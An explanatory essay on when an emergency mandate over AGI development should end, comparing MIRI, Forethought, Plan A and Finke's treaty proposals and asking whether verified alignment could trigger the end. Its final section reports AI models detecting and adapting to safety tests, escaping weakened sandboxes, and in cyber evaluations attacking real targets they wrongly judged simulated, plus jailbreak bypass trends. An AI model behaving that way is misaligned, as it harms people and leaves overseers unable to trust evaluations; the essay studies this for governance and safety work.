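# When an emergency AGI mandate should end: defining the close of the acute AI risk period

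## What is the acute risk period, and what would be handed over when it ends?

The acute risk period is the time when the development of advanced AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe and no lasting protection is in place. People who use the phrase are mostly thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best people at nearly all of it. Some of them doubt that ordinary politics and commercial competition can get the world through this period, and would give one project, coalition or agency exceptional authority over AI development until it ends. No such emergency mandate exists, but there are draft texts for international control of AI, including an agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a treaty by the research organisation Forethought. Anyone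 who wants to grant such authority has to say when it should end and who should then receive it.

### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "acute risk period" goes back at least to December 2017, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, set out its view of the world's strategic situation in a fundraising post. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future, which it thought would require a stable period in which humanity could work out what it wants. The acute risk period would have to end first, because MIRI expected people to make irreversible decisions catastrophically badly under strong time pressure. Ending it would take some risk-mitigating technology, which MIRI did not name. MIRI thought the most likely way to get that technology soon enough was to set an AGI to a small number of concrete scientific and engineering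 tasks. This would need a "minimal aligned AGI", a system that reliably pursues the aims its developers intend and has no more capability than the tasks require.

The developer comes further down the chain. It is an "operationally adequate" project with enough of a lead over its rivals to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. MIRI listed seven criteria for such a project: strong operational security, closed research, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, a security mindset, sufficient resources and a heavy priority on alignment work. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, describes the chain as the course of events that would least surprise MIRI if things turned out well, not as MIRI's own plan. In the discussion below the post, MIRI's side explained that trustworthy command meant, among other things, that non-technical leaders could not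 interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abort the project. Commitment to the common good included the humility not to rush into every idea that sounds good. All seven criteria are reasons to trust the people who hold the power, but none concerns giving it up.

By 2024 MIRI had lost most of its hope in this route. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that it had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about agreements between governments to brake frontier AI "for a very long time", until the world finds a realistic path forward. In the strategy update behind this change, MIRI still spoke of ending the acute risk period, and wrote that it now seemed more possible that humanity could take on a megaproject to do so. It also acknowledged that regulators might struggle to tell when it had become safe to go ahead. By December,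 MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

The phrase stayed the same, but between 2017 and 2024 the condition for ending the period changed from deploying a technology, which happens at a particular moment, to reaching a state of knowledge. The second condition is much harder to write into a legal clause, because knowledge arrives by degrees and experts will disagree about whether there is enough of it. One sign of this difficulty, noted by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), is that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares have proposed a treaty of unlimited duration, even though they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay.

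### One decisive act, or many smaller ones

People around MIRI call an action that could end the period a "pivotal act". The entry for the term on LessWrong, a forum that carries much of this debate, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. According to the entry, by late 2021 researchers were using the term for events that decisively settle a win or make one drastically more likely. In one of the entry's examples, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, so that a century of alignment research takes less than four days. The copies might still fail, so a pivotal act may improve the odds without ending the acute risk period. In Yudkowsky's own example, an AGI burns all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI models, so that nobody else can build a dangerous system.

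Andrew Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, argues that planning to shut down rival AGI laboratories by force does harm even before anyone acts on the plan. A laboratory with such a plan has to hire people who can tolerate a hostile stance toward the rest of the world. Other institutions will not want to work with it, and its own staff will start to distrust each other as the team grows. If the laboratory obtains a powerful technology, it will feel pressure to use it before competitors can react. Rivals who learn of the plan become frightened and race harder. Critch does think humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, but he thinks AGI developers should not be the ones planning them.

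Two months later, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (Critch, 2022) proposed pivotal processes as an alternative to pivotal acts. An example is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with a network of pulse emitters that shut down any equipment that appears to be running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part, with one designing the emitters and others installing them in their own jurisdictions. Critch expects the piecemeal version to cause less alarm and less recklessness.

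Yudkowsky replied sharply in the comments, asking who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. A commenter on Critch's earlier post similarly objected that handing the job to the United Nations does little good if nobody can persuade the United Nations to care. Both objections are fair, though Critch never promised that the coordination would succeed, only that attempting it is safer than leaving everything to one laboratory. A critic in the thread *Pivotal acts means something specific* objected to the concept itself, arguing that it artificially divides the range of possible actions and nudges people toward heroic ones, when complex systems mostly become safer in other ways.

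The choice between a pivotal act and a shared process also affects what the ending would look like. A single project that had carried out a pivotal act would have a lot of power to hand back, but one could at least date the ending. A shared process leaves less power in any one place, but no single participant could credibly announce that it was complete, and someone would have to keep operating the emitters for as long as anyone could build a rogue AI.

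### Whether the danger has an end at all

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) popularised the distinction between state risks and step risks, which EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* summarises. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and adds up for as long as the condition lasts, as the risk of an asteroid strike does. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving from one condition to another, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

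Suppose a condition carries a 1% chance of disaster each year. The total chance is just under 10% after ten years, about 40% after fifty and about 63% after a hundred, and it keeps growing until somebody changes the condition. A transition with a 10% chance of disaster carries that risk only once, and the risk ends when the transition does. Only a transition risk, then, has a natural end to which a mandate could be tied.

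The usual view puts AI in the second group. The EA Forum entry calls it perhaps the clearest example. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that risk spikes when someone creates the first superintelligence, then probably stops rising, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the superintelligence could prevent all later ones. In the second case, the danger ends on this account only if the superintelligence is powerful enough to prevent later catastrophes and is used to do so. If its owners decline to use it that way, or if it is safe but not dominant, another developer can still build an unsafe one the following year.

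MIRI's picture has the same feature. The LessWrong entry compares AI development to dealing from a pack in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for catastrophic. Dealing continues until an ace or some other card that stops the deal turns up. This is a state risk with a high yearly rate. Somebody has to end it, and it could return if the protection lapsed.

There may also be no identifiable moment of transition. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that superintelligence may arrive through a continuous, distributed process of incremental advances, with no specific launch moment, but he expects his conclusions from a simpler model that assumes there is one to still hold. That is probably fair for comparing earlier and later launch dates, but it works less well for drafting an end clause, which needs a specific event to trigger it.

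Atoosa Kasirzadeh goes further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), contrasting the "decisive" hypothesis, in which a superintelligence causes an abrupt existential catastrophe, with an "accumulative" one. In the second, smaller harms such as manipulation, disinformation, mass surveillance and cyberattacks interact and weaken institutions, markets and trust until a modest shock triggers an irreversible collapse. If she is right, the world could come through the arrival of AGI intact and still collapse later. A monopoly on frontier training would do little to prevent this, since many of these harms come from systems already in use. Her argument rests on systems analysis and scenarios, and she doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody could yet base an end condition on it.

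AI probably poses both temporary and ongoing risks. An emergency mandate is a reasonable response to the temporary risks, and perhaps to ongoing ones for which a permanent remedy is on the way. "Emergency" is a poor description of harms that continue indefinitely, which societies normally address with permanent law.

### What the holder of a mandate would have to give up

An emergency mandate would combine several separate powers, most of which are already in the proposals above. MIRI's adequate project has strong security and keeps its research closed. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better algorithms. Critch's emitters are a means of enforcement. Each power could go to a different recipient, and some are much harder to take back than others.

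| Power | What it lets the holder do | Who could receive it | Chance of taking it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly on frontier training | Be the only body that trains the most capable models | Licensed developers under national regulators, or a permanent international laboratory | Poor once several developers have caught up |
| Control of chips | Count, locate, ration or switch off AI chips | A permanent inspectorate, or national export-control offices | Poor once owners have moved chips out of sight |
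| Secrecy | Withhold methods, model files and test results | Outside auditors, member governments, or the public | None for anything the holder has published |
| Enforcement | Inspect sites, punish violations, disable hardware | Domestic courts and police, or a treaty body | Fair, if the laws and the staff remain |

A successful project would also possess the AI itself. Even if a government abolished the project's legal monopoly, the project could still own the only system of its kind and keep the influence that comes with it. A real handover would therefore have to include the model as well as the legal powers.

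Because the powers differ so much, they need not all be handed over at once. It would make sense to give auditors access to test results long before anyone publishes training methods, and to keep counting chips after the training monopoly ends. The mandate would then end in stages, each with its own end condition.

### Three events and two errors

People tend to use "the end of the acute risk period" for three different events: the danger falls, someone declares that it has fallen, and power changes hands. The danger can fall without anyone noticing, and the declaration may be wrong. The transfer of power is a legal and practical act. MIRI's 2017 chain of steps goes directly from the end of the risk period to a stable period in which "relevant actors" reflect on the future, with no step in which anyone certifies the change or transfers authority.

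The fall in danger, the official finding that it has fallen, and the transfer of powers could come years apart, in any order, or not at all. Defences might improve until the danger is small while the certifier, the person or body responsible for declaring this, stays deadlocked and the agency keeps its powers. A government might proclaim success before an election while the danger is as high as ever. Or the coalition might break up over money, leaving authority scattered among its former members even though nobody has certified that the danger has passed. The drafters of a mandate have to provide for each of these cases and, above all, set a default for what happens to the powers if no decision comes.

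The mandate could end too early or too late. If it ends too early, competition resumes while the danger remains, now among developers who may have inherited the project's methods. This could lead to the catastrophe the mandate was meant to prevent, and there may be no second attempt.

Ending the mandate too late does damage more slowly. One body keeps control of the most powerful technology in the world after the reason for it has gone, and becomes harder to remove. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that delay gives researchers more time for alignment but also lengthens humanity's exposure to every state risk (a danger that accumulates over time) that a good superintelligence might have removed. Bostrom also counts the people who die during the delay, 170,000 a day from disease, ageing and other causes. In his basic timing model, the best delay is usually a single-digit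 number of years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly.

That result depends on whom one counts. Bostrom considers only people now alive. For anyone who also counts future generations, extinction is far worse relative to a few years' wait. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances. But one can reject Bostrom's hurry and still accept that waiting does some harm.

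An open-ended mandate can last too long without anyone deciding to extend it, whereas ending one too early takes a decision. This is because each extra month seems a small harm compared with the catastrophe it might prevent, and the officials best placed to judge whether the extra month is necessary are often the ones whose authority depends on it.

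## What end conditions do existing AI proposals contain?

In November 2025 MIRI's technical governance team published a draft agreement under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want the halt to last until AI development stops being catastrophically dangerous, which they think could take decades. They suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

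- an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls on misuse and proliferation
- a globally monitored AI project that proceeds with caution

Governments could add requirements of their own, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power.

The four conditions appear in an explanatory section, outside the part that states would sign. The wording there is "may include", and the details are open to debate. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 covers all fifteen articles and describes how the parties can revise, review and leave the agreement, but it mentions no condition for ending it. Scher and colleagues also don't name anyone who would judge whether the world has met the four conditions. The monitored global project is an odd item on the list, because creating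 it would pass the mandate to a successor rather than end it.

### How MIRI's halt could end in practice

The agreement has unlimited duration, so the obvious way to end it is by amendment, which only the Executive Council can adopt, and only unanimously. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so either government could keep the halt in place indefinitely, whatever the experts concluded. Every three years the Council would hold a review conference, open to all parties, to check that the agreement was serving its purposes. The conference would be a natural occasion to consider whether the danger had passed, but the draft does not require it to do so and gives it no power to act on its conclusion.

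The coalition's technical body could also end most of the halt gradually, without an amendment, by repeatedly raising the compute thresholds, which set how much computation a developer may use to train a model. A new threshold stands unless the Executive Council vetoes it, whereas an amendment fails if the Council does nothing. The ban on superintelligence itself is in Article I, so lifting it would still require both governments to agree.

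A country that withdrew would still face the restrictions. It can leave with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, but during that year it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. If it later works toward superintelligence, the remaining parties may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

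The draft is much more precise about when an attack on a dangerous AI project must stop than about when the halt as a whole must end. The attacking state must publish the conditions on which it will cease, and must cease once the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has ended. The halt has no stated end condition and no certifier. This difference is understandable, since inspectors can see whether a data centre is still running, but nobody can yet see whether alignment is solved.

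The earlier *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, let many more governments block an ending. An amendment needed every party's acceptance, although silence for 90 days counted as acceptance if a fifteen-member council had recommended the change. Cutting the number of possible blockers to two makes a justified ending easier, but also a premature one, because two leaders under commercial pressure could agree to resume over everyone else's objections.

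In a 2026 conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues quote a public statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of signatories called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is both a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". One of MIRI's four conditions resembles the scientific requirement, but none corresponds to public support, and the amendment procedure does not require it either.

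### The dispute over an exit plan

People who prefer a controlled build-up of AI to a halt complain that MIRI's agreement has no exit plan. Its defenders reply that MIRI clearly wants humanity to build superintelligence eventually and has described never doing so as a catastrophe in its own right. They add that the draft creates a governing body that can change the rules, and that this body can use its judgement once developers produce credible safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. In their view, writing a more specific condition today would be pretence, because the people who eventually decide will know far more. Meanwhile, researchers could ask the body for more computing power for safety experiments.

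The critics accept much of this. But they argue that once the body starts approving safety cases, the world returns to a controlled build-up, only later and with less progress made in the meantime. They say MIRI's draft restricts AI research so heavily that it would slow the alignment work the exit depends on, and they would rather let researchers study the most capable models that can be safely contained. They also doubt that the agreement would hold for decades, because similar regimes often broke down in their war games.

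The complaint is partly that there is no test for ending the restrictions and partly that there is no route to passing one. The defence answers the first part fairly well, because a technical criterion written in 2025 could easily look foolish by 2045. It is weaker on who would apply the test, since the "governing body" is in effect the US and Chinese governments acting unanimously.

The missing route depends on a technical disagreement. If AI that is strong but not yet superhuman can do useful alignment research under safeguards, a long halt at a low level of capability wastes time. Scher and colleagues consider counting on this an irresponsible gamble. They argue that early AGIs may be unable to solve the problem quickly and may be neither aligned nor controllable, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. An end clause cannot settle this disagreement, but it could at least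 require the Council to review at set intervals whether the halt is helping or hindering alignment research.

### An interim treaty with a deadline

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a draft treaty with a time limit in its preamble. The United States and eight other democracies would found a joint project to build AGI, and members would agree to ban frontier training outside it. The treaty is explicitly interim, as were the first terms of Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which the project is modelled. Definitive arrangements must follow within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI arrived in 2031, the members would have until 2036.

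The draft defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the relevant human experts. An expert committee may decide, if necessary, when AI has crossed that line. The committee is the only certifier in the draft, and it certifies only that AGI has arrived, not that the danger has passed. Five years later the world could be safe, in the middle of a crisis, or living with a superintelligence that the project had built in the meantime. The clause sets a date for the members to renegotiate their agreement, but they would have to judge for themselves whether the emergency was over.

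Even the narrower finding could be disputed. The definition includes cost, so AI that outperformed people at almost every task could still fall short if it was too expensive to use for some of them. A member that benefited from the interim terms would have a reason to emphasize those tasks. The 2045 date usefully limits how long such an argument could cause delay.

The draft has no rule for a missed deadline. Votes are allocated by equity, of which the United States would hold 52%, and amendments need two-thirds of the votes, so the other members could not change the treaty without American consent. If the interim terms continued after 2045, the United States, which has the most power under them, could keep them in place by rejecting every alternative. Forethought describes the draft as a work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so it may just not have written this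 rule yet. But countries that worry about American dominance should want the rule settled before they join.

### Conditions for going ahead in Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by a decade. Superintelligence would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. Its plan therefore needs conditions for ending the delay.

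*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes a sequence of end conditions. Alexander contributed some of the plan's text. Under the plan, the two governments audit each other's AI chips and together raise a ceiling on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause at systems about as able as the most brilliant humans, and these systems then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres. At this stage safety depends mainly on the AIs being unable to escape, so people do not yet have to trust them.

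Once people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they hand the AIs what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Human leaders continue to make day-to-day policy, but an AI controls the nuclear missiles and can refuse an order to launch them for no reason. Building superintelligence requires stronger evidence than this handover does, because the alignment plan must provably work for superintelligence as well as for the systems people already trust. An intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build smarter AIs, starts soon after the handover. Alexander says he chose this timing for narrative flow, and that he would wait until 2100 if the AIs said they needed that long to be sure.

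In most discussions of emergency mandates, the powers return to governments or pass to a permanent institution, but in Plan A some of them pass to AI systems. Wrongly trusting those systems would be much harder to correct than raising a compute limit too soon, because they would already control the weapons. The advice on whether to go on to superintelligence would also come largely from the AIs.

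Alexander names no body that would certify full alignment. A critical review, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), finds the same gap in everyday decisions. It quotes a passage set in 2031 in which American regulators want to ban a promising Chinese training method that Chinese regulators consider safe. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping accepts a mutual ban. In the scenario, nations generally ban a practice when a majority of them, weighted by bargaining clout, agree that it is unsafe.

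The reviewer objects that international agreements are supposed to narrow this kind of bargaining, and that states will hesitate to make their economies vulnerable to a rival if they don't know how they would settle disputes. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect missiles in the air, whereas the equivalent signal for AI would come from a panel of experts, "notorious for disagreeing among themselves". A co-author of the plan replies that the team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that even their loose arrangement significantly improves on the status quo.

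That answer is reasonable for training methods, which governments can ban one year and permit the next, but much less reassuring for the decision to put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons. That decision might be impossible to reverse, and two governments that disagreed about whether the AI was safe would have no procedure for settling the dispute.

Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the leader of the AI Futures Project, write that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. In practice, it is more likely to slowly stop working. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for getting what people want out of the deal within a decade or two: arms control agreements tend to collapse, a country that had hidden even 1.5% of its chips might achieve a decisive advantage after somewhat more than a decade, and cheaper training would eventually put dangerous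 AI within reach of ordinary academic hardware.

Other proposals include thresholds for stopping development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a project plan from the beginning for the world after AGI and define levels of risk at which development must halt. These thresholds are worth having, but they do not end a mandate, because a project that paused its research for safety reasons could keep its monopoly for years.

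### Agreements that are meant to last

Some people think that nobody should ever build AI above a certain level. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, cites the physicist Anthony Aguirre for this view and infers that an agreement based on it should have no end condition. The position is coherent, and nobody would have to certify that the danger has passed. But the powers of inspection and enforcement would become permanent, and their supporters could no longer justify them as emergency measures.

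International law provides some ways to end or leave a treaty that has no exit terms of its own. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the parties can end any treaty by unanimous consent. A party generally cannot withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal, unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if the parties did not foresee it. Finke gives the example of an outside state gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories, but states that had read Finke's paper would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen this change.

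### Seven ways to end an agreement

Finke's paper is about ending AI agreements, a subject he thinks has received little attention. He assumes that the members of NATO and China agree to cap the computing power used to train an AI, that a few weaker states stay outside the agreement, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Ending such an agreement means raising the cap, probably in steps, so he writes about "relaxation conditions". A condition that ends the agreement permanently is a special case of these.

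Existing treaties offer little guidance on end conditions. None of the nine arms-control and environmental agreements Finke surveyed contains criteria for declaring its purpose achieved and ending it. Their final clauses mostly cover early withdrawal by individual states. START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet strategic weapons, had a 15-year term, allowed five-year extensions and required six months' notice of withdrawal. The Biological Weapons Convention has unlimited duration and requires three months' notice. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many other parties do not recognise it. No state has left the two treaties that protect the ozone layer.

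This may be due more to the hazards than to the drafting. Nuclear and biological weapons are state risks, so the treaties had no end point to describe. If AI is mainly a transition risk, these treaties are a poor guide to it.

Finke judges conditions by four desiderata, here in his order of importance:

- **Accuracy.** The condition should track the real level of risk, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper and others try to keep the agreement alive.
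- **Preservation of sovereignty.** States should keep a plausible way out if their own assessment changes.
- **Verifiability.** It should be clear to everyone when the condition holds.
- **Precedent.** States will trust a condition more if it has worked in earlier agreements.

The order assumes governments that fear AI about as much as governments in the 1960s feared nuclear war. Accuracy tends to conflict with verifiability, because progress in research or in a society's resilience is hard to establish beyond dispute. Finke rates seven types of condition as follows:

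| Type of condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition at all | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A set time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
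| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one researcher's qualitative judgements, and a few are doubtful. In the body of the paper, Finke rates precedent for having no condition as low. He rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but notes that it can be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused a given harm. Someone who wanted to prolong the agreement could also stage incidents, and a safe record under the cap would be weak evidence about what would happen without it.

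A fixed time limit is the easiest end condition to check. But developers who expect no renewal can spend the last years preparing to race, and companies know exactly when to lobby. If an agreement can end only after a particular state joins a global project, that state can keep the agreement in force by staying out.

Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's resilience, rates high for accuracy. Finke suggests that a council of experts might judge it, but deciding what to ask them is a problem. They could, for example, estimate the chance of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. (As printed, the paper's rule would end the agreement if keeping it made catastrophe much less likely, which is backwards.) But governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts, or be more or less cautious, and would see the council's verdict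 as a limit on their sovereignty.

Alternatively, the council could check solutions to a fixed list of problems, similar to the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Finke's candidates include AI with provable safety guarantees, a capable system that produces no harmful output under sustained attack by well-paid testers, and a model whose outputs researchers can fully explain. He recommends none of them and thinks none would be enough alone.

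Finke himself recommends imposing the cap for five years and using that time to agree on conditions for relaxing it. The parties would set up an organisation to propose these conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research and led to binding limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke would impose limits from the start because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was depleted.

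A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, at four months' notice. That is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, so the signatories would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. This notice period is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He does not derive the five years in a comparable way.

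Finke's design can deadlock because an extension needs agreement. A single signatory that wants to resume development may be able to refuse every proposal until the cap lapses, whereas under MIRI's draft one superpower can prevent the halt from ending. Finke offers a variation in which a subset of the signatories can approve the move to the next phase. Letting a subset approve an extension as well would help. The lapse could also be more dangerous than the starting point, because a compute cap does not stop improvements in data and algorithms, and after five years developers would be able to do more with the same chips.

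Finke also considers banning dangerous capabilities directly, such as self-replication without human help. A ban that covered only the dangerous systems would need no relaxation condition. However, nobody has yet written a definition of such capabilities that developers could not evade.

The table compares the end terms of these proposals.

| Proposal | End condition | Certifier | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
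| MIRI's draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Four suggestions in the commentary, none in the articles | None named; the United States and China must both approve an amendment | The halt continues |
| Draft treaty by Forethought | Definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner | An expert committee, for the arrival of AGI only | None stated |
| Plan A, as described by Astral Codex Ten | Full alignment before AIs take over the sovereignty layer; a provable alignment plan before superintelligence | None named | The pause continues |
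| Permanent ban, as described by Finke | None | None needed | The ban continues |
| Recommendation by Finke | Conditions that a new organisation proposes within five years | The organisation, under conditions that the parties have accepted | The cap lapses after five years unless the parties agree on conditions or a two-year extension |

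## Could verified alignment mark the end?

MIRI's agreement and Plan A both make the end of the emergency depend on alignment, but neither specifies a test that an AI would have to pass. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, offers a usable starting definition. AISI (2026) takes alignment to mean that a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits people have given it. Alignment would count as verified if people outside the project accepted the evidence for it.

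Nobody has such evidence yet. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), states that "alignment is not solved", and developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. But researchers already collect several kinds of evidence that bear on the question, and some could support much more than others. The table lists six, roughly from weakest to strongest.

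| Evidence | What people measure | What a pass would show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in tests | How often the AI misbehaves in staged situations | It behaves well in situations like those | Whether it behaves the same way outside a test |
| Resistance to paid attackers | How much effort skilled people need to make it produce harmful output | Misuse is difficult | What the AI would do unprompted |
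| A record in use | Incidents during real work | It has behaved well in the jobs people gave it | Incidents nobody found, and behaviour with more power |
| An account of its internal workings | How much of its computation researchers can explain | Researchers know why it behaves well | Whatever the account omits |
| A safety case | Whether a structured argument survives expert criticism | The known routes to catastrophe are unlikely or blocked | Routes nobody thought of |
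| Mathematical proof | Whether a formal statement about the system follows from its code | The statement holds in every case it covers | Whether the statement captures what people want |

### Tests, and models that suspect them

In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5.2 and rated its risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In one test, Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and counted how often it used credentials or files from outside. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, released in June.

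That is a big improvement in five months, though 3.1% would be far too high for an AI that ran a power grid or commanded weapons. Much lower rates are hard to establish by testing. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in a million attempts, testers need about three million independent attempts without a failure, and each attempt counts only if the system behaves as it would outside the test.

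This last condition is in doubt. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a figure repeated in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI has noticed the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

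A behavioural certificate uses what a model does in tests to predict what it will do elsewhere. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only because of the test. A model that has learned to please its graders, one with hidden aims and one that is simply well behaved could all produce the same transcript.

Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure. Normally this would show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model suspected it was being tested in 960 of them, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing, and passing 40 tests shows only that the rate is below about 7%. That limit could be too high, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may not believe it or act on it. It could also be too low, because a model might suspect a test without writing that it does.

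Anthropic has tried to measure the effect of evaluation awareness by examining models' internal states. An investigator with tools for reading those states reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores how far awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

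The complaint is a good one, because a certifier needs what the post calls evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves consistently whether or not it believes it is being tested. If developers could demonstrate that, it wouldn't matter much how often their models suspected a test. But to demonstrate it, they have to compare against cases in which the model suspects nothing, and such cases are getting scarce.

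Suspicion of being tested can also cause real-world harm, if a model decides that real people are part of a test. In July 2026 AISI ran cybersecurity evaluations with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). AISI says no real-world harm resulted. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then studied the model in simulated copies of the evaluation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). It frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

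Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model thought it was in a simulation. Good behaviour deserves much less weight in that case, so tests are better for showing that a model should not be certified as aligned than for showing that it should.

### Paid attackers and a record in use

Finke bases his condition about paid attackers on a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours on one system. They got harmful output in many cases, but no single approach worked on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Whether a system passes therefore depends on who attacks it and for how long.

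Defences have improved since. The British government's December 2025 announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* said that AISI's testers took minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for a later one, roughly 40 times as long. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some bypass. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity bypass.

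Such results matter for misuse, but they are limited evidence of whether an AI pursues the right aims. An AI could refuse every request from a terrorist and still have aims of its own. An end clause should treat resistance to attack as a separate requirement, so that a strong score on it doesn't make up for weak evidence elsewhere.

Real use reveals problems that staged tests miss. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wider access to Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026. The most concerning behaviour still appeared only later, during monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concludes that control should rely mainly on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation, with pre-release testing as only one part.

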